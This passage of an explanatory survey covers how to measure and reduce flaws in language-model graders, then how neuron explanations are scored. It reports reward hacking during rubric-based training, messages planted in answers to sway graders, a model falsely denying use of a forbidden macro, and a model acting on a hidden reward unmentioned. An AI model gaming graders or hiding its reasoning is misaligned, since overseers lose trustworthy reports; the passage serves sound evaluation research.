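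Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added a fixed piece of harmless padding to the answers and measured a length bias of 0.547 for the smallest grader, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. Length can even outweigh relevance. In an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues, described in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), some graders still gave high scores to long medical answers paired with unrelated questions.

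One remedy is to correct the results after grading. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval fits a statistical model to the verdicts and estimates what they would have been if both answers had been equally long. But useful detail also makes answers longer, so the correction can take away credit that a model deserved.

To test whether style affects grades, the evaluator can paraphrase the answers or remove headings and bold type, then grade them again. If the grades change, rewriting every answer in the same plain style before grading should reduce the effect. This requires an extra model call per answer, and the rewriting model may correct mistakes or add new ones.

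### Rubric wording, mark scale and repeated runs

An evaluator can test a rubric by changing its wording or the order of its items and grading the same answers again. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed order with a balanced set of orders. The top answer differed on 21–38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased grader. When Kohli (2026) reworded the instructions for nine graders in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, their joint accuracy changed by only half a point. These results are compatible because accuracy can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions. Shuffling the rubric's items at random requires no extra runs and prevents one order from favouring the same answers throughout. Averaging over several wordings gives steadier marks but requires one run per wording.

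The evaluator tests the mark scale by grading the same answers on two scales and checking whether their ranking changes. Comparing accuracy alone exaggerates the difference between scales, because a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer categories. But for the grader that Deng and colleagues tested, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was also lower on the finer scale, and handing uncertain answers to people took more human grading. With five categories, raising the required majority from 55% to 95% increased accuracy only from 59.3% to 64.1%, while the share of answers that the model graded itself fell from 92.8% to 54%. A coarser scale largely avoids these problems, but it gives the same mark to answers of different quality, so the evaluator needs more answers to tell two models apart.

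Running the grader repeatedly on the same input shows whether its verdict stays the same. This requires turning off caching, since the system may otherwise return the stored verdict. Norman and colleagues cite earlier work in which graders repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, but as little as 70% at temperature 1, where it picks more randomly. Taking the majority verdict of three or five runs reduces this variation but uses three or five times as much compute.

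Repeating the grading doesn't reduce a consistent bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 is perfect, but it also had the strongest order bias of the 21 graders. One of the two positions won 69% of the time, even though every answer appeared in both. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs together with an order swap. They also note that providers sometimes update a model without notice, which is a good reason to keep a fixed set of answers and regrade it occasionally.

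### Whether graders favour their own answers

A grader that usually ranks its own model's answers first may be biased, or those answers may be the best. Researchers can't tell which from the win rate alone, so they have looked for ways to hold answer quality constant.

Ansari and colleagues kept the answer fixed and changed the grader. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search platform. Each model then ranked all eight answers, without names and in random order. For each answer the researchers calculated

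self-preference = average rank from the other seven graders − rank from the model that wrote it

If the other seven models rank an answer 4.2nd on average and the model that wrote it ranks it 3rd, the self-preference is 1.2 positions. Self-preference averaged 1.22 positions, and all eight graders favoured their own answers. Leniency can't explain this, because a grader that ranks eight answers can't put them all near the top. The effect persisted without a rubric, and showing the models' names reduced it by only about 0.09 positions. It was smaller in simulated consultations with patients, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions.

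This design controls for the quality of the answer but not for the grader's own mistakes. A model that has learned an outdated dose will put it in its answer and then mark it as correct. It would also mark that dose as correct in another model's answer.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, came closer to separating the two. On questions that the grader had got wrong and a rival had got right, they measured how likely the grader was to vote for its own wrong answer. Then they replaced that answer with a third model's wrong answer and measured again. On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

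Across 16 models and nine datasets, the grader's uncertainty about hard questions accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier results lost statistical significance. On AlpacaEval, Qwen 2.5 models with up to 3 billion parameters showed no remaining self-preference, but it was 4.9 points at 7 billion, 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. Part of this may still be shared error, since a third model's wrong answer can contain a different mistake.

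Another approach is to estimate the quality of each answer separately from the grader's score. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an independent "gold" judgement from that score. In the version that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced, the gold judgement is the majority vote of three other models, so any errors those models share affect the result. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) applied statistical controls for quality to the scores of ten graders. Kimi K2.6 seemed to favour itself most, but nearly all the other graders also rated its work highly. With the controls applied and two graders that barely distinguished good work from bad excluded, the researchers found no positive self-preference. An analysis of all ten graders also found no significant effect, though the graders varied considerably.

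The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. The 1.22 positions by which models favour themselves in the medical study include the effects of shared mistakes and shared taste, which Roytburg and colleagues tried to remove. The cause matters less when ranking models, because a model that is the only grader gains either way. If all eight models grade and each favours itself by 1.22 positions, each gains only about 0.15 positions in the average ranking, and these gains largely cancel out.

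A grader may also favour answers from models in its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for this by having graders from different families score answers from different families, never letting a grader score its own output. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Pombal and colleagues that found self-preference even when the rubric used objective yes-or-no criteria, so a stricter rubric may not remove the bias. The safest remedy is to use graders from families that have no model in the comparison, but this may exclude the best graders. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* avoids the problem by comparing different set-ups of one model, GPT-5.1, which works only when the evaluator doesn't need to compare different models.

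### Replacing one grader with another

All these effects vary between graders, so a new grader can change a model's score even if the model's answers stay the same. Yang and colleagues compared upgrading to a larger model (Qwen3 at 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters) with upgrading to a newer release (MiniMax M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7). They also included GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, from other families, for comparison. The table shows how often graders gave the reference verdict.

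| Collection | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (419 pairs designed to mislead graders) | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM (894 pairs) | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena (1,997 pairs) | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict (200 answers, three grades) | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

In the two series, only the step from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B brought a reliable gain, on LLMBar (46.3% to 61.7%) and Chatbot Arena. Successive MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 points on the collections of pairs, and none of the nine comparisons was statistically significant. Samples of this size could easily miss a small improvement, so the releases may not be equally good. But an evaluator shouldn't assume that a newer or larger grader is better for a particular task.

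More accurate graders were generally less biased. On LLMBar, Qwen3-1.7B changed its choice on 32.0% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, while the four MiniMax models did so on 11.7% to 14.7%. The newest of the four, M2.7, had the highest rate. Across the eight graders, accuracy and this flip rate had a correlation of −0.957. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a grader that flips on a pair is wrong in one of the two orders. A flip rate of 32% therefore limits average accuracy across the two orders to 84%.

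Before replacing a grader, the evaluator should run the old and new ones on the same labelled answers and repeat the bias tests. To keep scores comparable, the evaluator also needs to regrade earlier models' answers, which may be the main expense if the archive is large. Yang and colleagues recommend reporting how many of the grader's replies the software could read and how it handled the rest, because a change in formatting can look like a change in accuracy.

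### Juries and debates

Letting several unreliable graders vote helps less than it could because their errors are far from independent, as the safety graders' shared mistakes showed. A larger jury is more accurate when each grader is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. For repeated runs of one Qwen3 model on LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found that errors had correlations of 0.944 to 0.972, where 1 means that the runs always err together. Five runs of Qwen3-1.7B voting together reached 48.2% accuracy, compared with 46.3% for one run. The MiniMax correlations were lower, at 0.664 to 0.706, but still left little room for improvement. Juries of different models were also less accurate than they would have been with independent errors.

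Kohli measured the loss for nine graders from seven families. With *k* graders and an average correlation *r* between their errors,

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Nine graders had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be equivalent to no more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. The jury was right on 72.0% of items, barely above its best member's 71.8%. If the graders' errors had been independent, it would have been right on about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

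Some of these errors are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But even on items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine graders were worth only 2.7 independent votes. Mixing model families helped little, as errors had a correlation of about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different families. Asking the graders to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and weighting votes by accuracy hardly helped.

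*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten graders provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. It also warns that treating every vote as a separate observation makes results look too certain. If ten graders each judge the same 100 pairs, the statistical test should count 100 observations, not 1,000.

Juries can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data, 21 grader configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they beat every individual grader. But in one of Kohli's other tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.2% alone, while the jury scored 77.7% because weaker members outvoted it. An evaluator with enough human labels to identify the best grader may get better results by using that grader alone. Without labels, a jury reduces the risk of relying on a bad grader, but the evaluator has to pay for every member.

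Yang and colleagues also had pairs of graders debate for up to three rounds. When Qwen3-1.7B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy on LLMBar rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7%, but GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so using it by itself would have worked just as well with less compute. Debates between two strong graders, or two from the same family, improved accuracy by 0.5 to 5 points.

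Even these gains may not come from the arguments. When the software couldn't read a verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. The researchers hadn't saved the original replies, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from readable verdicts replacing unreadable ones.

### Having one model audit another

An auditor reads the first grader's reasoning and answer and then gives the final verdict, instead of voting alongside it. In *Chain-of-Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this mainly on multiple-choice questions, adding a sentence that could sway the grader, such as a claim that leading experts recommended one option. With the expert claim, Qwen2.5-72B was right on 66.5% of questions alone and 82.8% when GPT-4o audited it, which was also better than the 78.0% GPT-4o scored alone.

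For comparison, the researchers had Qwen2.5-72B audit a smaller model from the same family, Qwen2.5-7B, and the result was 74.0%. This is weak evidence that an auditor from a different family is better, because the model being audited also changed.

A model that resists such sentences isn't necessarily a good auditor. When the added sentence claimed that most people had chosen an option, Kimi-K2.5 alone scored 87.5%, but accuracy was only 40.0% when it audited Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-4o was the best auditor for three kinds of added sentence, but it didn't help when the user stated a personal opinion. In that case, GLM-5 raised accuracy from 65.5% to 89.0%.

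Choosing the auditor according to the kind of sentence gave 88.4% overall on questions set aside for testing, compared with 82.4% with GPT-4o as the only auditor and 80.5% without an audit. But the evaluator has to know in advance which kind of sentence is present. Kimi-K2.5 alone also averaged 88.6% across the four kinds in the main experiment, about the same as the best audited system. Since an audit roughly doubles the response time, auditing makes most sense for an organisation that can't replace its first grader.

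## Grading text that is written to please the grader

Human labels and paired tests usually measure a grader's errors on answers that weren't selected for high marks. But a developer may have a model write 16 answers and keep the one the grader marks highest, or train the model on the grader's marks for hundreds of steps. Both methods favour answers that the grader marks too highly, so error rates measured on ordinary answers no longer apply.

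### Why the best mark overstates quality

Suppose each mark is the answer's true quality plus an error. The two are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1). Given two random answers, this grader prefers the better one 75% of the time. If a developer keeps the best-graded of 16 answers, its mark averages

1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.5

Here 1.77 is the average maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution, and √2 is the standard deviation of the marks. Quality and error vary equally, so on average half of the winning mark is quality (1.25) and half is error. Selection still helps, since a random answer has an average quality of 0. But a perfect grader would pick an answer with an average quality of 1.77, and this grader needs about 100 answers to do as well.

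Choosing the answer with the highest mark works less well when large errors are more common. Suppose that on one answer in 50, whatever its quality, the grader also adds a bonus so large that the answer beats any answer without one. A labelled sample of 200 would contain about four such answers, too few to change the agreement rate much. But 28% of batches of 16 contain at least one, and the winner's average quality falls to 0.92. In batches of 100, the share rises to 87% and the winner's average quality falls to about 0.56, while the winning mark keeps rising. If the errors follow a power law, so that enormous errors are rare but never negligible, the winner of a very large batch is hardly better than a random answer.

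Training a model on a grader's marks can do more damage than using the marks to select answers. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like those that got high marks, so a flaw the grader rewards may spread from one answer in 50 to nearly all of them.

### Training against a model grader

In reinforcement learning with a grader, the model writes several answers to each question, the grader marks them, and training makes the answers with above-average marks more likely. Researchers call it reward hacking when the marks rise because the model exploits flaws in the grading.

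In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. Either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B decided which criteria an answer met. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the results but took no part in training. On medical answers from before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%.

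Every 25 steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria newly credited by the training grader the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. Typical mistakes were crediting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, or crediting a claim the answer never made. The researchers ran each set-up only once, but larger Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise under GPT-4o-mini.

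A panel of models can be wrong too. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting a flaw in the grading themselves. They added 0.5 to an ordinary grader's mark whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight runs the model learned to exploit the feature, and the ordinary mark stalled or fell while the total rose. Exploitation began between step 68 and step 478, and it began earlier for features that good answers tended to have anyway. With a bonus for self-praise, the trained model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, down from 42.8 before training. Training without a bonus raised the score to 47.4.

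Even a grader that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse answers if the rubric is incomplete. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from before and after training. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it didn't. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less concise and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out.

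### Text addressed to the grader

An answer can also contain a message to the grader. In *Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability*, Lermen and Kvapil (2023) found that such messages could change grades from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but their samples were small and the effects mixed. On ten answers about fruit, one message barely changed GPT-4's average humour rating (from 2.1 to 2.0), while another raised it to the maximum of 5. On 24 deceptive plans, where a lower rating would help the writer, one message lowered GPT-4's average from 2.92 to 1.33, but another raised it to 3.29. Both models are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current graders. Interest in the problem has since grown. For *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) screened 863 works and surveyed 45 on attacks against graders, attacks carried out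 through graders, and defences that use graders.

### Models that represent their grader without saying so

In those experiments, people supplied or prompted the added text, but Anthropic's work on natural language autoencoders suggests that a model may take its grader into account unprompted. One example is the flag in which Claude Mythos Preview falsely denied using a forbidden macro, though this comes from a single training transcript and the motive remains uncertain.

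Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a toy test in which they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. They put a formula that rewarded even numbers in the system prompt, where developers normally put their instructions. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA explanations did mention the reward, and also described a suspicion that this was an alignment test.

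To check whether this information affected the answer, the researchers edited the explanations to say that even numbers brought a penalty. They used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited texts back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation at a single token. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. This is better evidence than the explanations alone, because the edit changed only the description of the reward, and the choice of number changed with it.

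However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, the size of the promised reward and even numerical details of the computation, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public API. The formula also stated what would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 may have treated it as an instruction from the developer. The test therefore shows that a model can act on a stated reward without mentioning it, but not how often models work out for themselves what a grader will reward.

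### Checking against a known answer or running the code

The most direct protection is to use a program instead of a model grader wherever a program can judge the answer. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three programs that compare answers to maths problems with a known solution. More than 99% of the answers each program accepted were correct. But the programs rejected 14% of correct answers on average, because fixed rules can miss that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same. On a set of general science questions, one program recognised only 47% of the correct answers.

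The researchers then had a small language model review the answers that the program had rejected. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 57.3% on maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when the program decided alone. Training took about a quarter longer. The combination is easier to exploit than the program alone, because the reviewer may pass a nonsensical answer that the program rejected. This happened with a reviewer that the researchers had fine-tuned for the job. It was more accurate on labelled answers, but the model being trained learned to exploit it, and the best result was 55.6%.

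For programming tasks, running the code on test cases serves as the answer key. A program could also have searched Claude's script for macros, and the false flag would not have affected the result. Such checks cover only what someone thought to test, so a model can still learn to pass them without doing the whole task.

### Marking the answer as data

When a model has to do the grading, the prompt can put the answer between markers and tell the grader to treat everything between them as material to judge, never as instructions. This takes almost no effort, but there is little evidence that it works. In Lermen and Kvapil's arithmetic test, the prompt clearly marked off the answer, yet text aimed at the grader raised the number of accepted answers from 8 out of 15 to 14. They didn't run the same test without markers, so the result shows that markers can fail but not whether they help. Markers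 also can't stop an answer from raising its grade through length, tone or false claims.

### Testing with empty and irrelevant answers

An evaluator can submit answers that contain no solution and count how many the grader passes. This test needs no human labels, because the correct pass rate is zero. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 kinds of non-answer on seven graders, using 471 maths problems and giving the graders the correct solution to each. One grader passed no kind on more than 0.4% of problems. Another, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, passed one kind on 84.7% of problems but almost never passed the others, so a test with only a few kinds could easily have missed the flaw.

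Testing graders on non-answers can reveal flaws that don't show up in their accuracy on ordinary answers. Six graders had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 93% to 99% on real answers from the model the researchers were about to train. Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned reviewer was more accurate on labelled answers than the model it came from, at 97.9% against 93.3%, but it passed two kinds of non-answer on more than 60% of problems. During training on hard questions, the model being trained exploited the fine-tuned reviewer in all three runs and the original in only one.

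The pass rate alone doesn't show which flaw a model will exploit, because the model also has to write that kind of answer in the first place. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated

exposure = answers per training step × share of answers of this kind × grader's pass rate for this kind

With 256 answers per step, a non-answer that makes up 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about three rewards per step. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of non-answer to take hold had the highest exposure, but it had the highest pass rate in only 6. No kind with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in these runs.

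All the exploitation happened on hard questions. When most answers to a question fail, training reinforces a passing non-answer about 2.6 times as strongly as it does on easy questions. An evaluator with little time should therefore check the hard questions first.

These predictions come from an artificial set-up. The small Qwen model in the experiment almost never wrote non-answers on its own (19 times in 174,760), so the researchers first taught it to write them. In runs without this initial training, it exploited nothing within 300 steps. The test also covers only known kinds of non-answer, and a more capable model may find others.

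### Retraining the grader on its false passes

An evaluator who finds answers that the grader wrongly passes can retrain the grader on them with the correct verdict. The closest evidence on whether this works comes from four runs in which Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one kind of non-answer completely, which is roughly what perfect retraining on that flaw would achieve. In two runs, they blocked the kind with the highest pass rate, which did not change which kind the model exploited first. In the other two, they blocked the kind that the model had previously exploited first. Exploitation then began only 10 and 20 steps later, with another kind.

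Retraining might do better than a rule if the grader learned to reject non-answers in general. It might also create new flaws, as Huang and colleagues' fine-tuning did, although they trained their reviewer on ordinary labelled answers, not false passes. To check whether the grader has learned the general pattern, the evaluator should leave some kinds of false pass out of the retraining and test the new grader on those. The evaluator should also repeat the human comparison, because a grader retrained to reject non-answers may start to fail good answers that are short or oddly formatted.

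Choosing a suitable grader may matter more than repairing a flawed one. Huang and colleagues found that graders that output only a verdict were much less likely to accept non-answers than graders that write out their reasoning first. They also saw no reward hacking in a training run with a verdict-only grader.

### Keeping a second grader out of training

A second grader whose marks are not used in training can show when the first grader's marks stop reflecting the quality of the answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, which is too expensive for marking every training answer but affordable for occasional checks. On medical questions, both scores rose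 at first. Around step 240, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The warning sign is that the two scores moved in opposite directions, since a second grader that was merely stricter would have given lower scores throughout.

This check helps in deciding when to stop training. On science questions, Claude's score peaked at 67.5% but averaged 50.4% over steps 400 to 600, so stopping at the peak would have saved about 17 points. On medical questions, it would have saved 3. These figures slightly overstate the benefit because the same scores were used to choose the peak and to measure it.

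As a remedy, Yang and colleagues left out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model couldn't count on any one criterion. With about half of the criteria left out, the average score late in training was 7 points higher on science questions and about 2 points higher on medical ones than without the remedy, and the change required no extra grading. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy.

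The second grader should make different mistakes from the first, and choosing one from another company may not ensure this, since graders from different companies often make the same mistakes. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly identical. In the experiment with planted flaws, some models learned to exploit a flaw, yet their Arena-Hard scores hardly fell. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's model grader rewarded the same features. The second grader should also mark some answers without the rubric, or it will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. It loses its independence if developers use it to choose among many training runs, because they are then selecting for its errors too.

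Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. The model in training writes answers with the rubric in view, and a program measures how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without it. This gap should shrink while the model is learning the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. But it can't reveal flaws in the rubric, because it measures only how well the model has learned the rubric.

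### Having people read the top-marked answers

People should regularly read some of the highest-scoring answers, because exploited flaws are most common there. In the example with the large bonus, the flaw affects 2% of all answers but 28% of the winners from batches of 16. Someone who reads 20 random answers has a one-in-three chance of seeing it, while someone who reads 20 winners will almost certainly see it, probably five or six times, which is often enough to notice a pattern.

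The readers shouldn't know the marks, and the evaluator should mix in random answers and top-marked answers from earlier in training for comparison. The comparison is needed because top-marked answers will fall short of their marks even when the grader has no exploitable flaw. In the first example, a mark of 2.5 went with a quality of 1.25. If the readers' ratings of the top-marked answers fall while the grader's marks rise, the model is probably exploiting the grader. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists a gap between rubric scores and human preferences as a possible sign of gaming, and suggests checking whether scores hold up under a different rubric.

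It is unclear how early such reading would reveal exploitation. Wang and colleagues dated its start partly by the share of high-scoring answers that contained the planted feature, and five of them checked in a blinded audit whether the feature was visible around that time. But they knew which features they had planted. A reader who doesn't know what to look for may take longer to notice, especially when the feature also occurs in good answers. The models exploited features of that kind earliest.

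## Scoring an explanation of a neuron or an activation

Scoring an explanation of a neuron doesn't require human labels, because the explanation can be checked against the neuron's recorded activations. Many scorers follow OpenAI's 2023 method but change one or two steps, usually to save money.

### What the explainer sees

Bills and colleagues gave the explainer the passages on which the neuron fires most strongly, because these led to better explanations than random passages. Accounts differ on how many passages were used. Atkinson and Feucht mention 50,000 texts and the top 20, while *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, of which the explainer saw the top five.

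The explainer reads each excerpt as a list, with one token and its activation per line. OpenAI first rescaled each neuron's activations to run from 0 to 10, which puts all neurons on the same scale. For example, if a neuron's activations run from 0 to 4, a value of 2 becomes 5.

The list takes up about four times as many tokens as the plain text, and people find it hard to read. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues instead showed the plain excerpt followed by a list of only the tokens with high activations, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 the score hardly changed, so a stronger explainer seems able to use either format.

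### Simulating the activations and correlating them with the truth

The simulator predicts activations on excerpts that the explainer hasn't seen, also on a scale from 0 to 10. OpenAI averaged the numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability that the simulator gave to each, rather than taking the most likely number. If the simulator gives 9 a probability of 60%, 8 a probability of 30% and 0 a probability of 10%, the simulated activation is 7.8. Averaging requires access to the simulator's probabilities, which many companies don't provide, so Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues had to use a GPT-3.5 model as their simulator.

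Suppose that an excerpt has ten tokens and the neuron fires on three of them:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true activations average 2.4 and the simulated ones 1.8. To get the correlation, a program multiplies the two deviations from these averages at each token, adds up the products, and divides by the square root of the two sums of squared deviations:

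correlation = 118.8 / √(142.4 × 129.6) ≈ 0.87

The explanation scores 0.87 although it misses one of the three firings. If it had missed the firing of 10 instead of the firing of 6, it would have scored 0.61, because strong firings count for more. If it had predicted a 9 at all three firings but also at one token where the neuron didn't fire, it would have scored 0.78. The correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions and not on their scale, so predicting 3 instead of 9 at both tokens would still give 0.87.

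The score also depends on which excerpts the evaluator uses. Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random excerpts may contain no firings. OpenAI therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mix of strongly activating excerpts and random ones. The random excerpts lower the score of an explanation that is too broad, such as "nouns", which would lead the simulator to predict firings in nearly every sentence. But the mix contains far more strong firings than ordinary text does, so a high score doesn't show that the explanation covers weaker firings.

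### Putting the simulated activations into the model

A more demanding test is to replace the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and see how far the subject model's output changes. At each token the subject model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. The evaluator compares these probabilities before and after the replacement, using a measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets are identical. The evaluator then repeats the test with the neuron fixed at its average activation, and calculates

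ablation score = 1 − (average change with simulated activations) / (average change with the neuron fixed at its average)

If the simulated activations change the output by 0.002 on average and the fixed value changes it by 0.010, the score is 0.8. A score of 1 means that the replacement did not change the output. A score of 0 means that the simulated activations did no better than the neuron's average, and a negative score means that they did worse. Unlike the correlation, this test depends on the size of the predictions, so the evaluator has to convert them from the scale of 0 to 10 back to the neuron's own scale.

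The test takes more compute because the subject model has to run again for every neuron tested, in addition to the simulation. Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI mostly used the correlation after finding it a reasonable substitute.

### What OpenAI found in 2023

About 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI said that most of these neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting neurons. The average score was about 0.15, and scores were lower in deeper layers. Asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanations raised the scores, as did using a stronger model to explain the neurons.

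OpenAI also looked for directions that would be easier to explain than single neurons. It started with a random direction in a layer and had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations. It then held the simulated activations fixed, adjusted the direction so that its true activations matched them better, and repeated the cycle. In layer 10, the resulting directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that the predictions account for once rescaled, so a correlation of 0.147 corresponds to about 2% and one of 0.718 to about 52%.

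This result supports the idea that neurons are the wrong unit to explain. But OpenAI had adjusted the directions to raise the same score it then reported, and a high score doesn't show that the subject model uses the direction for anything.

### Cheaper questions for the scoring model

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argued that predicting a number for every token is unnecessary for the features of a sparse autoencoder. Such a feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of what there is to predict is whether it fires at all. They proposed five other scorers:

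| Scorer | What it asks | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (2023) | How strongly does the feature fire on each token? | A long prompt and a prediction for every token |
| Detection | Does the feature fire anywhere in this passage? | One short verdict per passage |
| Fuzzing | Are the marked tokens in this passage the ones on which it fires? | One short verdict per passage |
| Surprisal | Does the explanation help a model to predict the words of a passage on which the feature fires? | Two readings of each passage, with no text to generate |
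| Embedding | Does the explanation resemble that passage more than others, as in a search engine? | Least of all, since a model with 400 million parameters is enough |
| Intervention | Does changing the feature make the subject model write text that fits the explanation? | Two generated texts per prompt |

Detection and fuzzing are most informative together. Suppose a feature fires on the word "the" in legal documents, and the explanation is "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, the scorer has to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones the feature fires on, and it can usually do this by looking for "the". In detection, it has to pick out the passages on which the feature fires, and the explanation doesn't help because nearly every passage contains "the". A high fuzzing score with a low detection score therefore suggests that the explanation names the right token but leaves out the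 context.

Each verdict is short, so the evaluator can test weak firings as well as strong ones. These tests show that explanations written only from the strongest examples can miss weaker firings. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a median accuracy of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. Precision tended to be higher than recall because the explanations mostly described the top examples, which often came from one or a few languages, and missed weaker firings elsewhere.

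Showing the explainer more varied examples doesn't fully solve this. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations based only on the strongest firings were specific but incomplete, but those based on equal numbers of examples from each tenth of the range of firing strengths could be too vague to mean much. Explanations based on a random sample of the passages where the feature fires covered more cases, though they sometimes covered the strongest firings less well.

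### Scoring by intervention

Most of these scorers test only what makes a neuron or feature fire, and two explanations can predict the same activations. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. Activations recorded on ordinary text may not distinguish the two, but changing the neuron's activation and checking the output could.

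Paulo and colleagues' intervention score is based on this idea. The subject model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature changed. A scoring model reads each continuation and calculates how likely the explanation is, given that text. The score is the average difference:

score = average of [ log *p*(explanation | text with the intervention) − log *p*(explanation | ordinary text) ]

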